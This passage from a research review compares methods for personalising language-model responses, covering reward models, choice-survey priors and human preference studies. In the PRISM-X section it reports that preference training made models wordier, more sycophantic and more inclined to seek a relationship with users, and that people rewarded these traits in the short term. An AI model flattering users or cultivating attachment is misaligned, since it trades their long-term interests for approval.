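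Ma and colleagues attribute their result to the generator having already seen a profile of the user. All 64 candidates were personalised to some degree, so the reward model could add little beyond selecting the best-written match. The swap therefore does not show that the profile in the generator's instructions was useless. Testing that would require generating new candidates from a stranger's profile.

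Their own method fits this explanation. It is a small network, shared by all users, that takes as input the generator's internal representations of the prompt, the profile and the candidate. It has no parameters for individual users, but it did about as well as VPL. It also selected better than four general reward models on all nine datasets. With 64 candidates, the best general model closed at most 23% of the gap to oracle selection on any dataset, and it did worse than random selection on two. A version of the shared network closed between 12% and 66% of the gap.

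Training a reward model on the right kind of text may therefore matter more than giving it information about the individual. However, three of the nine datasets provide little evidence about anyone's writing style, because they contain questions with reference answers that Gemini 3 Flash wrote for Personalized RewardBench, the benchmark described earlier.

Zhang and He did not report using one person's reward model to select headlines for other people, although their design would make this test easy. If the model worked equally well for everybody else, the gains would come from learning about headlines rather than about people.

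### Accuracy on choices and the quality of new text

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether the reward models that best predict choices also produce the best texts. They built a benchmark called Pref-LaMP from scholarly abstracts and their titles. In each comparison, the author's own title is preferred and the title of a similar paper is rejected. They could then measure how accurately a reward model predicted these choices and compare the titles it helped to generate with the ones the authors wrote.

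They did not use best-of-N selection, which they considered too slow. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model influences each step of the writing. At each step, the system considers the most probable next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks the one with the highest value of

log probability + λ × reward

The parameter λ sets the strength of the reward model's influence.

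As a simpler alternative, they put some of the user's earlier comparisons into the language model's instructions and used no reward model. They picked these examples at random or retrieved those most similar to the new abstract. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter language model, with ROUGE-1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Accuracy on choices (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model or examples | – | 45.46 |
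| Pooled reward model | 85.0 | 45.96 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 45.97 |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0 | 41.07 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 45.82 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 37.57 |
| User's examples, random | – | 47.42 |
| User's examples, retrieved | – | 48.90 |

The pooled reward model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but their titles scored the same. Of two versions of LoRe, the more accurate one produced worse titles on average, though its results varied widely between runs. Across methods and model sizes, the rank correlation between accuracy on choices and ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.15 to −0.11. With about ten methods, these values are indistinguishable from zero, so accuracy did not identify which methods generated the best text.

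The decoding method may be part of the reason. The pooled model and LoRe had almost identical ROUGE scores at all four sizes of language model, which suggests that the reward had little effect on either model's text. The comparisons may also have been too easy, because a reward model can often reject a similar paper's title for not matching the abstract, without any information about the author's style. Rezk and colleagues tested generation only on titles and only with guided decoding, so accuracy might still be a useful guide when a reward model selects from complete candidates.

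They also show that evaluating a reward model's results with the same model is misleading. The pooled reward model rated 99.9% of the titles it had guided as better than the unguided ones, but guidance improved ROUGE-1 against the authors' own titles by half a point.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, retrieved examples beat the best published method by about 3 points. But with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they scored 39.95, slightly below the 40.32 the model scored without them, while LoRe scored 41.40. A small model may not be able to make good use of a long set of instructions.

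The gain from examples may not be entirely personal, however, because eight titles by any researcher in the same field would also show the model what such titles look like. Rezk and colleagues did not test another person's examples, so it is unclear how much of the 3.4-point gain over the unaided model depends on the examples coming from the right author. The swap that Ma and colleagues used would measure this too.

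### Training against a non-personalised answer

A system with access to someone's history also has to detect when the history does not help. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026) tried to train a language model to do this with a method called PR². The model can answer directly or first search the user's earlier questions. When it searches, it writes its own search terms, reads up to three results, and then either searches again or answers.

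PR² trains its model with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier. The model answers each question five times, and a judge model grades each answer on how well it covers the points the user wanted. GRPO normally compares each grade with the group's average. PR² also subtracts the grade of an answer generated without the user's history. This is meant to reward the use of personal information only when it improves on the non-personalised answer, so that the model learns to give a generic response otherwise.

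Removing this comparison from training lowered the average score for all three language models they tested.

| Language model | Non-personalised | PR² without the comparison | PR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.336 | 0.439 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.375 | 0.446 | 0.495 |

The comparison therefore improved scores by 10% to 11%. It is a better control than most personalised methods have in training, and some evidence suggests it is needed. When Gemma3-4B was simply given items retrieved from the user's history, it scored 0.370, slightly worse than with no personal information. Retrieving more history could also hurt PR². With five results per search instead of three, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.526 to 0.467.

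It is doubtful, however, that the models learned when to fall back. Searches became more frequent during training, and Amirizaniani and colleagues do not report how often the finished models answered without one. The published formula also makes the explanation hard to accept:

advantage = (grade − non-personalised grade − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the non-personalised answer scores 0.3 and the five attempts average 0.5, an attempt that scores 0.6 beats both but has a negative advantage, because 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The formula also subtracts the same amount from every attempt at a question, whether or not the attempt used the user's history, so it doesn't directly reward leaving the history out. The improvement in the table may be real, but it could have a cause other than a learned fallback.

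The large lead over the non-personalised answers is also hard to interpret. PR² was trained on grades from the same judge that scored the final test, while the model that wrote the non-personalised answers had no such training. A model trained on the same grades without access to anyone's history would have learned what the judge and most users look for, so it would be a much closer equivalent of the population-average response.

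## Choice surveys: population priors for new respondents

Choice surveys have an equivalent of the population-average response, which most studies of recorded choices and writing lack. In these surveys, people choose between options described by a few attributes, such as price and travel time, and a model estimates how each person trades one attribute off against another.

Suppose a traveller can take a train that costs 40 Swiss francs and takes 120 minutes, or drive for 60 francs in 90 minutes. The model gives each option a utility, which is the sum of its attributes multiplied by the traveller's weights. With weights of −0.05 per franc and −0.02 per minute, the train has a utility of −4.4 and the car −4.8. The multinomial logit model then turns utilities into probabilities:

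P(option j) = exp(utility of j) / Σ exp(utility of each option)

With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and it gives the train a probability of 60%. The ratio of the time weight to the cost weight is the traveller's value of time, 0.4 francs a minute or 24 francs an hour. Driving saves half an hour for 20 francs, or 40 francs an hour, which is more than the time is worth to this traveller. If the time weight were −0.04 per minute instead, the value of time would be 48 francs an hour and the train's probability would fall to 45%.

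### The hierarchical Bayesian model

Nine or so choices rarely determine a person's weights precisely. A hierarchical Bayesian model therefore assumes that each person's weights β come from a population distribution, which it estimates from everyone's choices:

β ~ N(μ, Σ)

Here μ is the list of mean weights. The covariance Σ describes how much people differ on each weight and which weights tend to vary together. As a person makes choices, the model applies partial pooling to all of their weights at once. CAPE's regression works similarly for preference profiles.

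In *Individual-Level Parameters*, Kenneth Train (2009) gives an example of anglers choosing where to fish. The weight on having a campground at the site has a mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, so 53% of anglers like campgrounds and 47% dislike them. This distribution describes the population well but is almost no help in predicting whether a particular angler wants a campground.

For someone who has made no choices, the model averages the choice probabilities over the whole distribution. *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (2026) describes this calculation, which it calls mixed logit. If half of all travellers had the lower weight on time and half the higher one, the model would give every new traveller a 52% chance of taking the train. A developer who knows characteristics such as age or the purpose of the trip can let the mean depend on them, but people with the same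 characteristics still get the same prediction.

### A prior from a language model

A new product or service has no survey to learn from. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tested whether a language model could instead supply a prior, which is an estimate of a person's weights made before observing any of their choices.

Because weights have no natural units, they asked Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, for quantities such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, and converted the answers into weights. An answer of 24 francs an hour makes the weight on a minute 0.4 times the weight on a franc. They then put the same spread around every weight. The uninformed prior used for comparison has the same spread but centres every weight on zero, as if people were equally likely to enjoy and dislike high prices.

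They used seven public datasets with between 384 and 1,304 people each:

- Swissmetro covers choices between train, car and a proposed high-speed underground line.
- LPMC records real trips in London on foot, by bicycle, by public transport and by car.
- Cars and Cars CN cover conventional, hybrid and electric cars in the United States and China.
- EV pairs a petrol car with an electric one.
- Beer offers two six-packs or no purchase.
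- Bank pairs credit-card offers.

Arcanjo and colleagues set aside 100 people from each dataset as new users and fitted the hierarchical models to the rest. They held back three of each new user's choices for testing and revealed the others one at a time.

### Accuracy before any choice

The table shows the percentage of test choices that each prior predicted correctly before the system had observed any choice by the user.

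| Dataset | Uninformed | Language model, task only | Language model, with characteristics | Hierarchical | Hierarchical, with characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| LPMC | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Cars CN | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| EV | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
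| Bank | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

When personal characteristics were included, the language model's prior beat the uninformed one by 5 (EV) to 40 (LPMC) points. The uninformed prior is a weak baseline, though. On Swissmetro and LPMC it did worse than random guessing, which would score 35% and 25%. It centres the weights on zero, which favours options with extreme attributes. For example, half of the imagined travellers like long journeys, so a two-hour walk would appeal to them.

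The population-based models still outperformed the language model's prior on every dataset except Beer, where the hierarchical model without personal characteristics matched it. On Swissmetro, this hierarchical model's lead of 5.9 points was not statistically significant, but its probabilities were significantly better. On the other five datasets it led by 7 to 12 points, even though it had no information about the users and the language model had a description of each one.

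The hierarchical model without characteristics is the closest equivalent here to a population-average response. The language model's prior from the task description alone resembles a generic response, since it uses general knowledge and no data about these people's preferences. The hierarchical model was 5.5 to 24.3 points more accurate than that prior, with an average gain of 10.6 points.

Other ways of using the language model did not change the overall findings much. AutoElicit, an existing method that asks the model for the weights directly, using 100 differently worded instructions, scored 69.3% on Swissmetro but did significantly worse than Agentic-Priors on LPMC, EV and Beer. Having the language model predict choices directly from the user's description was never significantly better than using it to build a prior.

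### The covariance swap

The hierarchical prior could perform better because it has a better mean or a better covariance. To find out which, Arcanjo and colleagues combined the language model's mean with the population's covariance, and the population's mean with the plain covariance from Agentic-Priors.

Before a respondent had made any choices, this changed the language model's prior by at most 2 points on any dataset, and the hierarchical model by about 1. Most of the gap therefore came from the mean. When a system had no history of a respondent's choices, population data helped mainly by showing what the average person prefers, and knowing which preferences go together added little.

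Swissmetro is a partial exception. In a separate test on this dataset, Arcanjo and colleagues set the prior's mean for each user by averaging eight answers from the language model. This prior scored 61.7% with the usual spread and 70.1% with a much narrower one, slightly above the hierarchical model without characteristics. The language model's mean was therefore accurate enough to match the population's, but the wide spread had lowered its score. With the narrow spread, however, predictions improved slowly as users made choices, because the prior gave little probability to values far from the language model's guess. After six choices, accuracy was only 72.1%, against 77.0% for the hierarchical model.

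Covariance mattered more once the system had observed some choices. The next table gives accuracy at the last step that all users in a dataset reached. The language model received users' personal characteristics, but the hierarchical model did not.

| Dataset | Choices observed | Language model's prior | Language model's mean, population covariance | Population mean, plain spread | Hierarchical |
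|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 6 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| LPMC | 3 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Cars | 12 | 67.8 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 72.8 |
| Cars CN | 12 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.5 | 55.3 |
| EV | 3 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Beer | 5 | 73.6 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| Bank | 11 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 77.9 |

On Beer and Bank, the population's covariance almost made up for the language model's poorer mean. Comparing the last two columns tests shared structure more directly, since both methods start from the population mean and learn from the same choices. Knowing how people's weights vary together added 0.5 to 3.3 points, with an average of 1.4.

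Even that gain may not come entirely from correlations. The population covariance also contains the variance of each weight, so the system learns quickly about attributes on which people differ and slowly about those on which they agree. A version with those variances and no correlations would separate the two effects, but Arcanjo and colleagues did not include one.

### How large a survey the prior is worth

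Arcanjo and colleagues also fitted hierarchical models with characteristics to surveys of different sizes, and found the size at which these models began to outperform the language model's prior. They measured performance by accuracy and log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the option the person chose. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

| Dataset | Survey size, by log-loss | Survey size, by accuracy |
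|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 10 | 6 |
| LPMC | 18 | under 6 |
| Cars | 7 | under 2 |
| Cars CN | 6 | 3 |
| EV | 18 | under 3 |
| Beer | 38 | 65 |
| Bank | 12 | 4 |

On Cars, a survey of just two people, who made 15 choices each, predicted new users' choices more accurately than the language model did. The figure of 65 for Beer is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19 to 432. The log-loss figures also make the language model look slightly better than it is, because hierarchical models fitted to very few people are badly overconfident. On Cars CN, the language model's prior had a somewhat worse log-loss than the uninformed one, yet by this measure it was still equivalent to surveying about six people.

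A short calculation shows why such small surveys are enough. If researchers knew each respondent's weight exactly, predicting a new person's weight from the mean of N respondents would give an expected squared error of (1 + 1/N) times the population variance. With ten respondents, this error is 10% above the lowest possible when everyone gets the same prediction. A language model's guess would have to fall within about a third of a standard deviation of the true mean to do as well.

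Language models are often further off than that. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) had models such as GPT-4o stand in for the respondents in six political-science choice experiments. The models often reproduced how frequently people chose each attribute level, and sometimes whether an attribute made an option more or less popular. They did poorly on the size of these effects, on differences between groups and on individual choices. Hung and colleagues treat even the aggregate agreement as an upper bound, since the models may have seen the published results. Models may also have seen the Swissmetro survey, which has been public for about 25 years.

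Better models might narrow the gap. Arcanjo and colleagues tried seven alternative models, all with 31 billion parameters or fewer, on up to three datasets. Most came within 4 points of their main model. They did not test a leading commercial model, so their survey sizes apply to cheap models.

### Personal characteristics and observed choices

Adding personal characteristics to the hierarchical model raised its initial accuracy by 7.2 points on LPMC and 7.9 on Beer, compared with changes of −0.4 to 1.8 points on the other datasets. The LPMC characteristics include whether someone has a driving licence and a car in the household, and the Beer ones include how often a shopper buys beer and the price they usually pay. These are close to being past choices, which may be why they helped more than age or income did on the other datasets.

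The language model used the same information less reliably. Adding respondents' characteristics made its prior significantly more accurate on Swissmetro, LPMC and Beer, but significantly less accurate on Bank, where it had only the customer's age, gender and income. It probably inferred too much from these details, as the models in MirageBench did from casual facts about a user.

Observed choices improved accuracy more than characteristics did. Characteristics alone added 2.5 points on average. Without them, the hierarchical model's accuracy rose by an average of 12.0 points across the seven datasets between the first and last steps, including gains of 3.8 on Bank and 32.2 on Beer. The large gain on Beer probably reflects stable habits, such as buying nothing, that a population mean cannot match to individuals.

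A user's first few choices can also replace a survey. On Swissmetro, the language model's prior reached 68.8% after three choices, about what the hierarchical model achieved with none. On LPMC, EV and Beer, the language model's prior was no longer more accurate than the uninformed prior after one observed choice.

In *Optimal Price Targeting* (2021), Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal used supermarket records to decide which households should receive a mayonnaise coupon, and estimated the seller's profit per 100 customers. Giving everyone the coupon earned $6.45. Seven machine-learning models that chose recipients using basic demographics all earned less, between $4.47 and $5.87. With further demographics and purchase histories, they earned between $6.33 and $7.41. A hierarchical model that learned from purchases and basic demographics earned $7.53. The standard errors are mostly around $0.40, so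 the ranking of the better methods is uncertain.

A 1996 study of coupons, *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, found that targeting based on a single observed purchase gained 50% more revenue than giving everyone a coupon. Targeting based on short purchase histories gained 2.5 times as much as the blanket coupon. Both studies measure what the seller earns, so neither shows that shoppers were happier with the personalised offers.

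It is less clear that a language model can use a long record by reading it. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes an evaluation by Peng and colleagues in which language models imitated individual survey respondents. Accuracy, measured as how close an answer came to the person's own, was 0.734 with no personal information, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.748 with the full personal record. But in Kinzinger and Hartmann's own tests on a German household panel, accuracy rose as the model received more of a person's past answers.

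### From survey options to written responses

Choice surveys pose a simpler problem than the one an assistant faces. Researchers fix the attributes and options in advance and assume that a person's weights stay the same from one choice to the next. The models in Agentic-Priors had at most 14 weights per person. An assistant has to write the response itself, and two responses about back pain can differ in wording, order, tone and many other respects that no list of attributes covers.

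Even within a survey's limits, a model that predicts choices well may not lead to good decisions. Smith and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how well a model predicted purchases and how much profit its coupons earned. Similarly, the accuracy of reward models is only weakly linked to the quality of the text they help to generate.

The hierarchical models also had nearly ideal conditions, because the test users came from the same population as the people in the training data and faced the same kind of choice. For a question with no existing survey data, a developer would have to run a small survey or rely on the language model's guess.

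## What people say when shown personalised and generic responses

Researchers can show people the responses an assistant writes for them next to other responses and ask which they prefer. This tests personalisation more directly than predicting survey choices. Some studies have instead asked third parties to judge on a user's behalf, which shows what the judges think the user would like.

### Win rates against a generic response

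*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports a small human trial of PReF, a method that fits each user's weights on shared features. The 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in technical fields. Each compared 30 pairs of answers, and PReF learned their weights from the first 15 choices. The other 15 pairs each contained a generic GPT-4o response and a personalised revision of it. To make the revision, the researchers generated many versions with random traits, such as formal or humorous, and selected the one that best matched the volunteer's weights.

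Volunteers chose the personalised answer in 67% of these comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. If all 420 comparisons were independent, the interval would extend only about 4.5 points either side, rather than 9.6. It is probably wider because the volunteers differed greatly. Some chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested few-shot preference optimisation, which trains a language model to adapt to a person from a few of their past choices. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters entirely on simulated users' choices. They recruited 50 people from several continents, who made some choices between responses and then judged new responses to 11 questions. The personalised responses won 68.2 ± 1.9% of comparisons with the original model's generic responses, and 72.3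 ± 1.3% of comparisons with responses from a model trained to imitate varied responses from the same training data.

These margins of error look small for 50 people. If the participants differed as much as PReF's volunteers did, a 95% interval would extend about seven percentage points on either side of the win rate. The preference for the personalised responses would still be clear.

Neither study shows how much of the preference depends on knowing the individual, and Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest that this omission matters. In those simulations, a model given ordinary preference training, apparently without any examples from the user, beat the original model in 72.4% of comparisons. Their best personalised version without written user descriptions beat it in 82.6%. Ordinary training therefore achieved about two-thirds of the personalised version's lead over an even split. Singh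 and colleagues did not show the ordinary model's responses to real people.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 participants preferred a personalised assistant's responses to a non-personalised one's in 62% of comparisons. They also liked responses that asked before taking action. Many people may share that preference, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to personalisation.

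### Personalised against pooled training

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a much larger study and included a pooled model. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training.
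- The pooled model was the same model after DPO training on the PRISM participants' choices, without a record of who made them.
- The personalised model learned from those choices together with the identity of the person who made each one.
- The prompted model was a Llama model whose instructions described the participant.

The personalised model represents each user by a learned ten-token input placed before the prompt. This input is a weighted mix of components shared by all users, so the method relies on shared structure much as reward factorisation does. As with Personalized RM, training also uses a generic input that represents an anonymous user.

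Participants had four rounds of conversations. Three covered the same kinds of topic as the original study, and the fourth added emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening prompt and picked the best of four models' responses. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

Participants preferred both the pooled and the personalised model to the generic and prompted ones by statistically significant margins. Kirk and colleagues describe the gain from personalised over pooled training as marginal, so most of the improvement over the generic model required no information about the individual. Similarly, in the simulated results for CAPE, the population average covered about three-quarters of the distance from the generic to the oracle response.

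People's preferences may differ more than the small gain suggests. Participants had each supplied about 46 ratings on average, on responses of no more than 50 words, and their tastes may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues point out that people who ask similar questions may like similar answers, so a pooled model can learn what suits them without knowing who they are. A population-average response has the same advantage if it is based on the mean preferences of people who ask a particular question.

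The pooled model is the closest comparator in these human studies to a population-average response, but it is not equivalent, because DPO does not maximise the average reward when users differ. None of the studies showed people a response written from the population's mean preferences. Kirk and colleagues' personalised model could have provided a closer control, because it can also run with the generic input in place of the user's own, which would change only the information about the user. Participants tried four models, but this version was not among them.

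People may also give high ratings to undesirable behaviour. Kirk and colleagues found that preference training made models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in a short experiment, but the traits could harm them over time. Since both trained models were trained on the same choices, this makes their lead over the generic model harder to interpret, but affects the comparison between them less.

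The prompted model is most like current products, which typically personalise by adding information about the user to the model's instructions. It lost to the pooled model, although it processed 38 times as many tokens when answering. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the prompted model. Some versions used only demographic facts, while others added a summary of the person's stated preferences and past choices. The differences between versions were minimal, even when the model had 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. Stronger models may make better use of such a summary. None of these experiments randomly assigned a commercial assistant's everyday users to personalised and generic versions.

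Participants also said they would rather state or demonstrate their preferences than have a system infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. This favours methods based on asking users, such as CAPE, though it does not show that asking produces better responses.

### Ratings by third parties

Third-party judges have been less favourable to personalisation. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used a language model to list attributes of ChatGPT users, such as being a Java developer, from their conversations in the public dataset WildChat. They then paired 47 users with 41 questions from another dataset, and three annotators recruited online decided which attributes should affect the answers.

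Five language models wrote responses using attributes that most of the annotators had marked as relevant. The same annotators compared these with generic responses on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic response) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). They judged each attribute separately, giving 1,101 ratings in total.

The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones. This figure includes ties, so it does not mean that personalisation usually made responses worse. The mean rating was 3.18, slightly above the neutral value of 3, so the annotators saw little benefit on average. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral, while Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B scored lower.

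The users had not asked these questions, and an attribute such as someone's job is a weak guide to how they want an answer written. The annotators also had to guess what a stranger would like. These differences could explain why the results were less positive than the win rates from PReF and FSPO. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge.

In another respect, the test favoured personalised responses, because human annotators had already removed most of the irrelevant attributes. Each annotator marked about 20% of attributes as relevant, while the language models marked 40% to 60%. One model marked a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music. These results support the earlier evidence from simulations that models apply personal information too widely. Training can reduce the problem. After Zhang and colleagues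 trained a small model on the annotators' decisions, the share of the attributes it selected that the annotators had also marked as relevant rose from 27% to 61%.

Zhang and colleagues also had the language models judge the responses, and compared their ratings with the annotators' average.

| Judge | Mean rating | Rank correlation with the annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
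| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every model rated personalisation more highly than the annotators did. Llama had the highest correlation but also the most inflated ratings, so a judge can order responses fairly well and still exaggerate how much better the personalised ones are than the generic ones. Several of the open models rated responses higher when they explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, such as an interest in machine learning. The annotators showed almost no such tendency.

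Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the human ratings, but these reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3. The ratings were hard to predict because the annotators' correlation with one another was only 0.325. If rank correlations behave like ordinary ones, a fourth annotator with the same level of agreement would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The reward models therefore did not do much worse than another person would. A perfect predictor of the opinions that annotators share could reach about 0.77, so the models could still improve a lot. Collecting ratings from the users themselves might help more than a larger reward model, because annotators would no longer have to guess a stranger's preferences.

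### A description of the user against fragments of history

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can recognise the response that people think suits a particular person. They built 200 personas, starting from 20 real people's profiles, and generated questions and answers for them. Nine evaluators picked the answer that best fitted the persona and was most helpful. The benchmark contains 8,298 pairs of answers, and a model gets a pair right if it picks the same answer as the evaluators.

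Tao and colleagues gave models the persona, items retrieved from the persona's stored memories, or no personal information. Models consistently did best with the persona. In most cases, they did no better with retrieved memories than with no personal information. For example, someone from north-east China asked what to eat to recover after skiing. The system retrieved information about a fat-loss diet but nothing about where the person came from, so it could not take the region's climate and food into account.

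This suggests that a short description of the relevant facts is more useful than scattered pieces of history. But the test favours the description, because the evaluators used the same persona to decide which answer was right. The memories were also artificial. A language model had selected online posts, reviews and similar items as likely to interest the persona, so they may have revealed little about what the persona wanted. The finding is weak evidence against retrieving a real user's own choices or writing, which did help larger models generate scholarly titles.

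Even with the persona, the best model, GPT-4.1, was right on 80.0% of pairs. On questions specific to the persona, its accuracy fell from 90.6% in the easiest group to 69.1% in the hardest. In that easiest group, the evaluators' choice scored higher on an automatic measure of wordiness 84% of the time, so a model could do well there without the persona by favouring the wordier answer.

Tao and colleagues measured only whether models agreed with evaluators about fictional people. In PRISM-X, where real people judged responses written for them, a detailed description of the participant added little beyond basic demographics. The two results are compatible if models recognise a suitable answer more easily than they write one, or if real people's preferences depend less on the facts in a profile than the evaluators assumed.

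### How well simulated users predicted people's choices

PReF and FSPO both had higher win rates over generic responses with simulated users than with real ones.

| Method | Win rate with simulated users | Win rate with real users |
|---|---|---|
| PReF | 83% after 10 choices, 85% after 20 | 67% after 15 choices |
| FSPO | 82.6% | 68.2% |

Win rates with real users were about 14 to 18 points lower than with simulated users, probably partly because simulated users have simpler and more consistent tastes. Each of PReF's simulated users cared about exactly two traits, and the method had learned its features from users of this kind. Singh and colleagues added details to their simulated users until the users chose consistently. This reduced the average entropy of their choices, a measure of unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69.

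Kirk and colleagues tested simulation more directly by having GPT-4o play each of their participants in the same experiment. The simulated participants reproduced the broad ranking of the four models, so simulations can be useful for detecting large differences between methods. This gives some support to the finding that a population average beats a generic response by a wide margin, but less to CAPE's five-point lead over that average, which is a much smaller difference.

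GPT-4o predicted participants' individual choices far less accurately than their own consistency would allow. The simulated participants also raised different topics, resembled each other more than real people do, and were more influenced by a response's position on the screen. A simulation could therefore rank a personalised method correctly and still be wrong about which users it helps. This possible error matters for PrefDisco's finding that questioning users often made responses worse, because none of these human studies tested an assistant that asks users about their preferences in conversation before answering.
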